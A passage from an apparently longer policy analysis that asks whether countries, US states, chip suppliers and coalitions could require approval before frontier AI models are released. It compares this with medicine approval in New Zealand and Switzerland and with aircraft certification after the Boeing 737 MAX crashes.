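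Each government therefore has a reason to wait for the other, since acting alone would lose its developers customers and bring only part of the safety benefit. KSAT reports that the two are working on a way to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. That would help them respond to an accident, but it would not oblige either of them to hold back a model.

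## Why can small countries require approval for foreign medicines and aircraft?

New Zealand has about five million people and no large drug company, yet foreign companies cannot market a new medicine there until a government regulator approves it. Almost every country has a similar rule. Countries also decide which airliners may fly in their airspace, although only a handful build large ones. Companies usually comply, though they often reach small markets late.

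### How does New Zealand approve a foreign drug?

To sell a new drug in New Zealand, a company applies to Medsafe, the health ministry's medicines regulator, often with thousands of pages of supporting data. Medsafe checks how the company makes and tests the drug, and usually asks one to three rounds of questions before judging whether the benefits outweigh the risks, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Health's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2025). A full assessment of a drug with a new active ingredient took 244 working days in 2023–24, not counting time waiting for the company's answers, while Australia's target was 255.

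Medsafe often avoids repeating a larger regulator's work. About half of its approvals use a shorter route, in which staff start from a foreign regulator's assessment report and concentrate on the key data. This route took 198 working days for new active ingredients, so it saved less time than one might expect.

New Zealand opened a much faster route in July 2026. Medsafe's *Verification Pathway for New Medicine Applications* (2026) explains that a drug qualifies if two recognised regulators have fully approved it. The recognised regulators are those of the United States, the EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, Switzerland and Singapore. Medsafe then mainly checks that the company is offering New Zealand the same product, and decides within 30 working days.

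The company must supply both regulators' assessment reports, and at least one set must be essentially unredacted. An approval that relied on another country's decision doesn't count, because otherwise New Zealand might count one regulator's review as two. Medsafe can still refuse a medicine, and it excludes gene therapies and some other high-risk medicines from the fast route. It is too early to know how many companies will use the fast route.

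### Why do small countries get new drugs late?

Research commissioned by the drug industry found that companies registered only 131 of 441 modern medicines in New Zealand between 2011 and 2020, the fewest of the 20 rich countries it compared. The industry wants faster approvals and more public money for drugs, so it had a reason to publicise that number. The ministry accepts that New Zealand ranks low but thinks Medsafe's speed has a relatively minor effect. It thinks the small market and the long wait for public funding matter more.

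Studies of other countries also suggest that slow regulators are not the main problem. *Review Times For New Drugs And Submission Delays* followed 241 drugs that the United States or the EU approved between 2014 and 2018, and tracked applications in five markets until the end of 2022. Median review times ranged only from 9.2 months in Japan to 14.1 in the EU. But the median application reached Australia 18.5 months after the company first applied anywhere, and Australia received applications for only 63% of the drugs. Companies applied about six months earlier, on average, for drugs with moderate or high medical value than for the rest. Almost half of the Australian application dates were missing, but the results were similar when the researchers estimated the missing dates.

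Switzerland approved 40 applications for drugs with new active substances in 2025, after a median review of 392 days, according to Swissmedic's *Benchmarking 2025* (2026). The EU took 420 days and the United States 266. Companies applied in Switzerland a median of 405 days after applying in the United States, and Swiss approval came 485 days after American approval, so most of the delay occurred before the Swiss regulator received an application. Switzerland is home to Roche and Novartis, two of the world's largest drug companies, so hosting an industry does not guarantee early access to its products.

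The delay is longer when measured from a medicine's first application anywhere. The median Swiss application in 2025 came 569 days after that first application, compared with 69 days for the EU, 700 for Australia and 807 for Japan, according to Swissmedic's *CIRS study on authorisation times for human medicinal products* (2026).

Older data show the effect of market size more directly. *Patents and the Global Diffusion of New Drugs*, by Cockburn, Lanjouw and Schankerman, examines launches of 642 drugs in up to 76 countries between 1983 and 2002. A quarter of new drugs had reached a typical high-income country after two years and a typical low-income country after nine. With patents and price controls held constant, a country with 10% more people waited about 1% less time, and one with 10% higher income per person waited about 4% less. In the paper's model, a company enters a country once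 the profits it expects before the patent expires exceed the cost of entry. The developer of Heron, the imaginary AI model from earlier sections, had to make much the same comparison.

Büssgen and Stargardt (2022), in *Changes in launch delay and availability of pharmaceuticals in 30 European markets*, studied 492 drugs first launched between 2000 and 2017. The average delay fell from 37.2 months for drugs launched in 2000 to 11.8 months for those from 2017, but some of that drop occurs because the data end in mid-2020 and exclude later arrivals. Of the drugs launched between 2015 and 2017, 91% were available in Germany but only 19% in Latvia. Both countries belong to the EU, where a single approval covers most new drugs in every member state, so approval cannot explain most of that gap. The more likely causes are probably low prices and few customers.

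Apart from approval rules, AI developers have fewer reasons than drug companies to delay a release in a small country. A drug company needs a distributor, doctors who know the drug and often an agreement on price, whereas an AI developer can open its app to another country at little extra cost. A country that now gets most new models on launch day would notice the delay from an approval rule much more than a country that already waits years for medicines.

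Small regulators can shorten the wait by working together. Switzerland, Australia, Canada, Singapore and Britain share drug reviews through the Access Consortium. In 2025, companies using these joint reviews applied in Switzerland a median of 79 days after applying in the United States, compared with 460 days for companies that asked Switzerland to rely on an earlier foreign decision. Each figure covers only eight drugs, and companies may have chosen the joint review for drugs they already wanted to launch early. Still, a joint review can begin at once, without waiting for another country's decision.

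### How does a country approve an aircraft built elsewhere?

The aviation authority in the manufacturer's home country examines a new airliner first. For Boeing this is the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and for Airbus it is the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA. The authority uses calculations, ground tests and test flights to check the design against published safety standards, and issues a type certificate if the design passes. Other countries' authorities then validate the certificate by reviewing the home authority's work, concentrating on novel features and on points where their own rules differ. Some small states simply accept the certificate. The Chicago Convention of 1944 supports this system by giving countries common minimum standards and confirming that each controls its own airspace.

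Countries can ground a foreign aircraft when they stop trusting the regulator in the country that makes it, as several did with the Boeing 737 MAX. Crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia on 10 March 2019 killed 346 people. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March, and the EU, Britain, Australia and Singapore followed on 12 March, while the US regulator, the FAA, still considered it safe. The FAA grounded it on 13 March, by which time much of the world's MAX fleet had already stopped flying. Australia and Singapore build no large airliners, but they could close their airspace to the MAX without agreement from Boeing or the US government.

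The authorities also made separate decisions about when the aircraft could return.

| Authority | Grounded the MAX | Cleared it to return | Main conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States (FAA) | 13 March 2019 | 18 November 2020 | New flight control software, rewiring, a sensor test, pilot training in a simulator |
| EU (EASA) | 12 March 2019 | 27 January 2021 | The same physical changes, a way to silence a false stall warning, a temporary ban on one type of precision approach |
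| China (CAAC) | 11 March 2019 | 2 December 2021 | Approved design changes, pilot retraining, clear findings about the crashes |

This time EASA carried out its own analysis, flight tests and simulator tests rather than simply accepting the FAA's judgement, according to AVweb's *EASA Approves 737 MAX Return To Service*. It finished ten weeks after the FAA. The two authorities disagreed about the stick shaker, which vibrates the pilot's controls to warn of a stall. A faulty sensor had set it off throughout both fatal flights. EASA let crews silence a false alarm by pulling a circuit breaker, and Canada wanted the same. The FAA rejected the idea because reaching for the breaker might distract the pilot, according to The Columbian's *European regulator moves to clear Boeing 737 MAX for flight*.

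Engineering News' *European Union aviation regulator has cleared Boeing 737 MAX* (2021) reports that the aircraft had the same hardware and software in Europe and North America. The differences were in what pilots could do and where they could fly. Heron's developer faced a similar choice between retraining the model for everyone and adding a filter in one country.

EASA's *Boeing 737-8 and 737-9 (MAX) Aeroplanes* (2021), an order on pilot training, also applied to foreign airlines that needed EASA's permission to fly into the EU. The Albanian Civil Aviation Authority (2021) based its own directive on EASA's, so Albania had detailed conditions without having to test an aircraft.

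Regulators that rely on another country's review can also inherit its mistakes. Other authorities largely relied on the FAA's review when they first accepted the MAX, and the FAA had left much of the checking to Boeing employees. China was the most cautious about letting the aircraft fly again, and its airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023.

### Would the same approach work for frontier models?

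Drug companies and Boeing can wait for approval because their products sell for years. A new drug typically has about ten years of patent protection left when it reaches the market, so a company that reaches Switzerland 485 days late still has most of that time to earn money there. Boeing went back to selling the MAX in China after an interruption of several years. By contrast, Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026 and had a newer version about three months later. Even New Zealand's fast route for drugs, which opens only after two other regulators have finished, allows ten working days to check the application and another 30 to decide. That total of about eight weeks would take up more than half of the three months between the two versions.

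Regulators could save time by reviewing only what has changed since the last version, as medicines and aviation regulators do. The FAA approved the MAX as an amendment to the 737 certificate it first issued in 1967, but its reviewers failed to grasp how dangerous one new piece of flight control software could be. An AI regulator that looked only at the changes to Heron would run a similar risk, because a small change in training can give a model abilities that nobody intended.

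It is also harder to use an unapproved aircraft than an unapproved AI model. An airline cannot hide a Boeing 737, and no insurer would knowingly cover one flown illegally. Medicines are easier to smuggle, but most patients get them through a doctor and a pharmacy. New Zealand allows doctors to prescribe unapproved imported medicines if they discuss the evidence and risks with the patient, so an approval system can tolerate some exceptions. But someone who disguises their location can reach an unapproved AI model in minutes. Hospitals, banks and government departments would be more likely to obey an approval rule for AI, since they have auditors and sign contracts. The rule would therefore control use by large organisations much better than use by individuals.

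Shared standards make it easier to apply for approval in another country. Drug companies present their evidence in an internationally agreed format, so they can give Medsafe most of the file they prepared for a larger regulator. The FAA and EASA required the same software even though they disagreed about a circuit breaker. Frontier AI has no such shared standards. American officials measure hacking ability, while Chinese officials mostly look for unacceptable content. If ten countries each required approval, a developer might therefore have to prepare a different file for each.

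New Zealand can approve a drug in 30 working days only because two other regulators have already examined it properly and written down their reasons. No country requires a frontier model to go through such an examination before release. When the US Commerce Department cleared Fable 5, it published no assessment that another government could use, and Britain's AI Security Institute does not issue approvals.

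If the United States began approving models, a country like New Zealand could require proof of American approval and add a short check of its own. That would cost little and delay launches by weeks at most, as long as American officials shared their reasoning, which classified tests would make difficult. The first approval does not have to come from a host state. New Zealand accepts Singapore's full approval of an American drug as one of the two approvals it relies on. But a developer would have to be willing to apply outside the host state first, and drug companies usually start with the United States because it is the most valuable market. Until some government takes on the first review, a small country that requires approval will have to judge the safety case itself and accept that some models will come late or not at all.

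## Which other places could impose a condition on release?

California is arguably better placed to hold back a frontier model than any country except the United States and China, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based there. Britain and France each have one notable laboratory, companies in the Netherlands and Taiwan carry out vital steps in making chips, and several countries host large data centres. The EU's influence comes mainly from its customers, and it could gain more by acting with other countries that have customers of their own.

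### California

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made some releases illegal. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the bill covered anyone who trained a model with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. A developer could not release such a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or enable critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The same rule applied to using the model inside the company for anything beyond training and testing it.

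California's SB 1047 would have set a condition on release but not required pre-approval. The developer would have judged the risk itself, and the state's attorney general could have sued if the developer got it wrong. To turn this into an approval rule, the legislature would have had to name an authority that had to agree before release, and find people able to judge a safety case.

OpenAI opposed the bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, warned in a letter that it could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state, as ANSA (2024) reported. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, called this a "tired argument" because the bill would still apply to companies serving Californians from outside the state, according to Fortune (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost regardless of their use.

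Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, became law in 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) shows that it keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations, drops the cost test and adds duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Like SB 1047, it defines developers by what they have trained, regardless of where they are based. But it leaves out SB 1047's ban on dangerous releases and only requires developers to publish a report on a new model by the day it launches.

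If California passed an approval rule, a company could not escape it just by moving its headquarters. Tesla moved its headquarters to Texas in 2021 but kept many of its engineers in California. An AI developer that did the same would still have people in California building the model and preparing its launch. If the engineers left too, California could still set conditions for sales to Californians. In 2023 the US Supreme Court rejected a challenge to the state's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although most of the affected farms were in other states.

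California could stop less if a developer moved away, though. SB 53 does not state how far it reaches, and California courts generally presume that state laws do not apply outside the state, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). While Heron's developer is in San Francisco, a California judge can order its executives not to launch the model anywhere. If the company and its staff moved to Texas, California could probably block the release only to Californians. It would then be a market of about 39 million people rather than something like a host state. Most companies would struggle to persuade hundreds of senior researchers to move, but the threat to leave becomes more believable if a rule delays every launch by months.

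The federal government is a more serious obstacle. Federal law overrides conflicting state law, so Congress could override a California approval rule by statute. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to do this for many state AI laws, saying states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). A House discussion draft in June would have frozen such laws for three years while letting states regulate the use of AI within their borders (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026)). A condition on release falls between development and use, so a court might have had to decide whether the freeze covered it.

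President Trump has also tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but a state may back down anyway. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026 before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The federal bill that Lori Trahan is drafting would leave stricter state laws in place, so the threat to California's laws could shrink if Democrats pass it.

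### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws even though the leading developers are based elsewhere. They are in much the same position as a country that hosts none of these developers, except that Congress can overrule them.

New York's law covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. Google and Meta have large engineering offices in New York City, so the words "in part" may extend the law to models partly built there, even before anyone in the state can use them. The law applies only to models with some link to New York. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that this limit could protect it from challenges under the Dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that restricts how far states can interfere with interstate trade.

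Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version of New York's law in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. That version banned large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended law of March 2026 removed the ban. So California and New York, which both have Democratic governors and strong supporters of AI regulation, each came close to banning dangerous releases and then decided against it.

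New York's remaining requirements look a little like a licence. From January 2027 a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee towards the regulator's costs. The statement lists the company's owners, addresses and contacts, and the company must renew it at least every two years. It doesn't cover model safety, but the legislature could add an approved safety case to the filing. The legislature would also need to raise the penalties. Cooley reports maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which a company with billions in revenue could treat as a launch cost.

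Illinois's law covers models above the same computing threshold, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency will enforce it, and private citizens cannot sue under it, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. The yearly audits that set Illinois apart check a company's compliance but do not delay any particular release, so a model could be released and replaced between two audits.

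Legislators from California, New York and Illinois have begun to work together. In a letter published by Senator Scott Wiener's office, they ask frontier developers to negotiate a joint framework for pacing their work, with independent checks. The letter has no legal force, but matching approval laws in all three states would put a much larger market at stake than a law in one, and would cover California, where most of the developers' staff work.

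### What could Britain demand of Google DeepMind?

Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, in 2014 and merged it with its Google Brain team in 2023 to form Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models. Google DeepMind has researchers in London and a large staff in California. Google controls the servers, the products and the launch date.

A British approval rule could apply to the people in London. Parliament could make it a crime for a company in Britain to help release a frontier model without approval, or to send an unapproved model's weights abroad. Britain already restricts some transfers of technology. In 2022, for example, the government stopped the University of Manchester from licensing a vision sensor design to a Chinese company.

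If such a law came into force just before a Gemini launch, it might well cause a delay. Google would need to ensure that nobody in London was still working on the model, and might have to replace specialists at short notice. Given time to prepare, however, Google could keep the weights outside Britain, have Californian staff finish the training and launch from there. British researchers could work on earlier stages that the rule did not cover. A rule that covered those stages too would give Google a strong reason to move the work, and Britain would lose some of the people it needs to assess frontier models.

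The rule would also treat developers unequally. Britain has no comparable leverage over OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, so Google could reasonably complain that it alone had to wait for British permission to sell a model in America. A rule that covered only sales in Britain would treat all developers alike, but it would give up the leverage Britain gets from having DeepMind in London.

### What could France demand of Mistral?

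Unlike Google DeepMind, Mistral has no foreign parent company that could finish a model and launch it elsewhere. France is therefore its host state and could order it not to publish a model's weights. Mistral has published the weights of many of its models, so a French rule would prevent releases that no government could later reverse.

EU law would make it difficult for France to impose its own approval rule. The AI Act sets common rules for the whole EU. According to its first recital, these prevent member states from adding their own restrictions on developing or selling AI systems unless the Act allows them. France could argue that an approval rule is justified by national security, which the Act leaves to member states. But a general rule for commercial models would be hard to justify on that basis, and Mistral could challenge it in court.

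An approval rule that applied only to Mistral would do little for safety. Mistral trails the leading developers, so by the time it can build a model with a dangerous ability, an American or Chinese company has probably already released one. French governments have also treated Mistral as Europe's best hope of depending less on American AI, and would be reluctant to slow it down while its competitors carried on. If Mistral caught up, France's power over it would matter much more, but France would also be more tempted not to use that power.

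### Chips and data centres

ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the smallest features on advanced chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses these machines to manufacture most of the chips that train frontier models, including those designed by Nvidia and Google. Anthropic told investors that most advanced chip manufacturing is concentrated in Taiwan, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). If the Dutch or Taiwanese government cut off supplies for long enough, it could slow every frontier developer.

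But neither government could easily stop the release of a particular model. ASML sells its machines to chip manufacturers, which take months to install them and months more to produce chips in quantity. Other companies then build the chips into servers, which go into data centres. A year or two may pass before a new machine contributes to training a model. If the Netherlands stopped exporting machines the day before Heron's launch, Heron would still launch on schedule, because its developer already has the chips.

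Withholding spare parts and maintenance would work faster, since lithography machines need regular servicing. It would still reduce the supply of chips for phones, cars and hospitals as well as AI. A better-targeted rule might let TSMC ship AI chips only to buyers who promised not to let anyone use them to release an unapproved model. Taiwan would then have to track chips through several companies and countries, and it could punish violations only by refusing the next shipment. That might worry a developer planning next year's data centre, but it would not stop one that was ready to release a model.

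The United States also has strong leverage over both companies. ASML makes the light source, a key part of its most advanced machines, in San Diego. Under its foreign direct product rule, the United States also claims authority over some goods made abroad with American technology. After Washington extended that rule in 2020, TSMC stopped making advanced chips for the Chinese company Huawei. The Dutch government, under American pressure, has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019. These cases show that chip restrictions can last for years when Washington wants them. Using the same restrictions against American developers would be harder, particularly for Taiwan, which relies on the United States for arms and sells most of its advanced chips to American companies.

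Countries that host large data centres, such as the United Arab Emirates, could forbid anyone to train or run an unapproved model on their territory, and cut off the electricity if a company disobeyed. A company halfway through training a model there might lose weeks moving a saved copy to machines elsewhere. A finished model is much easier to move, since its weights are only a file. The developer could serve its customers from another country if it had enough spare chips, and the host country would probably lose the next investment.

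The Recursive, a technology news site, puts the American share of the world's frontier computing power at roughly three-quarters, so most developers could go elsewhere if a Gulf state imposed a condition on release. Washington can also decide who gets American chips. Lau and colleagues report that in November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule against Chinese developers renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. Anthropic has warned investors that future export controls could limit where it builds. A Gulf state that used American chips to delay the release of American models might not get many more chips.

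A country could instead try to attract a whole company. Austria reportedly urged the EU to explore bringing Anthropic to Europe after the United States imposed restrictions in June. The Recursive argues that moving probably wouldn't free the company from American influence, because it would still depend on American chips and cloud providers. But the new host could gain power over launches, since its courts could reach the company's executives and model weights. Both the host and the United States might then be able to stop a release.

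### How much revenue could the EU put at stake?

Developers publish little about their sales by region. The best available figures are for Anthropic, which had revenue of nearly $4.6 billion in 2025 and made nearly two-thirds of it in the United States, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). All other countries together supplied a little over a third, so a coalition without the United States could have put at most that share of Anthropic's revenue at risk.

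Reuters gives no separate figure for the EU, but a rough estimate is possible by assuming that customers outside the United States spend in proportion to the size of their economies. Excluding China, where Anthropic does not sell Claude, the EU makes up about 31% of the economy outside the United States. It would therefore account for about 31% of the 35% of revenue that comes from abroad, or about 11% of Anthropic's total revenue. Adding Britain, Japan and Canada brings the share to about 17%.

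Both estimates are probably too low, because rich countries likely spend a larger share of their income on AI than poor ones. Meta and Apple each earn more than a fifth of their revenue in Europe. Anthropic called Europe, the Middle East and Africa its fastest-growing region in late 2025, according to CNA's *AI startup Anthropic expands in Europe with offices in Paris, Munich*, so the share may have risen since. A plausible range is 10% to 20% for the EU alone and 15% to 30% for the four together. OpenAI's share could differ, because consumers make up more of its business.

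Counting users would greatly overstate how much revenue comes from other countries. Nearly 80% of consumer use of Claude was outside the United States in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to triple overseas workforce as AI demand soars beyond US* (2025). But many consumers pay nothing, and subscriptions brought in only $789 million that year.

These shares can replace the invented ones in the earlier cost comparison. As before, Heron earns 100 a month worldwide, the review takes three months and the file costs 30.

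| Who requires approval | Monthly sales there | Cost of launching late there | Cost of skipping it, if Heron sells for 12 months | Cost of skipping it, if Heron sells for 4 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU alone | 11 | 63 | 132 | 44 |
| EU, Britain, Japan and Canada, with one shared file | 17 | 81 | 204 | 68 |
| Every country outside the United States, with one shared file | 35 | 135 | 420 | 140 |

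The developer applies in every case if Heron sells for a year, but skips the EU and even the coalition of four if Heron sells for only four months. A larger coalition makes the developer more likely to apply, but it does not make the developer hold Heron back worldwide, because that costs 330 in every case.

The cost of 30 for the file is probably much too high for a leading developer. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or $5.6 billion a month. On that scale, a cost of 30 would be about $1.7 billion. Even an elaborate safety case might cost closer to $56 million, or 1 on the same scale. The developer would then apply for EU approval even if Heron had only one month left to sell there. The gain from approval would be smaller than 11, because some European customers would have kept paying for an older model anyway,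 but it would only need to exceed 1.

The EU alone is probably large enough to make most developers go through a review, if cost is their strongest objection.

### Could the EU stop a launch outside Europe?

The EU would have more influence on launches elsewhere if it banned the sale of all of a developer's models in the EU whenever the developer released an unapproved frontier model anywhere in the world. This would go much further than the AI Act. It would threaten the developer's sales of older models, which could otherwise continue while it withheld a new one from the EU.

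The threat might work if the review is fast. Assume the file costs 1, the review takes one month and the developer launches one model a year. Delaying the launch worldwide costs at most 101, while a year's exclusion from the EU costs 132, so the developer waits. If the review takes three months, waiting costs up to 301 and the developer would rather leave the EU. That holds even if Britain, Japan and Canada join the ban and raise the cost of exclusion to 204.

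Frequent launches weaken the threat, because the developer has to wait each time. With three launches a year, even one-month reviews could cost it 303. The cost would be lower if customers were content with the older model while they waited. If each delay cost a third of that month's sales, three reviews would cost about 103, and the developer would stay in the EU.

Carrying out the threat would also take older models away from Europeans who relied on them, perhaps because the developer had launched a model in Texas that no European could use. The American government would almost certainly call this an attempt to regulate America from Brussels, and might respond with tariffs. Developers with few European customers would have little to lose. These would include many Chinese companies and any company that gives its weights away and earns its money elsewhere.

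The EU would first have to pass the law. The Commission would have to propose it, and the European Parliament would have to approve it, along with at least 15 of the 27 national governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The EU is currently simplifying its digital laws, so even an ordinary approval rule for its own market would face strong opposition.

### Joint licensing and mutual recognition

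Countries could require approval jointly in two ways. Under joint licensing, one body would review Heron's safety case, and its decision would apply in every member country. Under mutual recognition, each country would keep its own regulator but accept the others' approvals, so Heron's developer could get approval in London and then launch in Tokyo and Toronto without another full review.

Some of the groundwork exists, but none of it gives anyone the power to approve a frontier model. Several governments founded a network of AI safety institutes in 2024, and its members have tested models together. The AI Act also lets the EU recognise testing bodies from countries it has an agreement with, for checks on high-risk systems.

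In 2023, a group led by Robert Trager, a political scientist at Oxford, proposed a more ambitious scheme in which an international organisation would certify countries instead of companies. Inspectors would check whether a country had adopted minimum standards for AI and was enforcing them. Members would refuse to import goods made with the help of AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting specialised chips to them. The Netherlands and Taiwan could then use their position in the chip industry as part of a common policy, with less risk of facing retaliation alone.

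If the United States refused to take part, members would have to exclude American models and any goods that companies anywhere had designed or made with them, which by 2026 could include a large part of world trade. The threat of exclusion seems too costly to carry out against the leading AI country, although it might work against a smaller one that wanted to host developers under weak rules.

Under mutual recognition, every member accepts every other member's approval, so developers will apply to the quickest and most lenient regulator. A small country might lower its standards to attract companies, since most of the people at risk live elsewhere. Members could reduce this problem by requiring two approvals, as New Zealand does on its fast route for medicines, or by letting any member reopen a decision if that member publishes its reasons. Either safeguard would slow reviews.

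Joint licensing avoids this competition but requires governments to give up more control. If the joint body rejected Heron by a narrow vote, a Japanese minister might have to explain why Japanese companies could not use a model that Japan's own experts had judged safe. Governments may also hesitate to share test results that describe how to misuse a model, because each additional country is another place they could leak from. Under a narrower agreement, members would use the same file format and share most of the testing but decide separately. This would avoid some of these disputes and still save developers work.

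Each member would also be tempted to leave once a valuable model was waiting for approval. If Canada left, Canadian businesses would get Heron immediately, and the developer would have less revenue at stake in the remaining countries. The developer or the American government could encourage Canada to leave by offering it early access or better trade terms.
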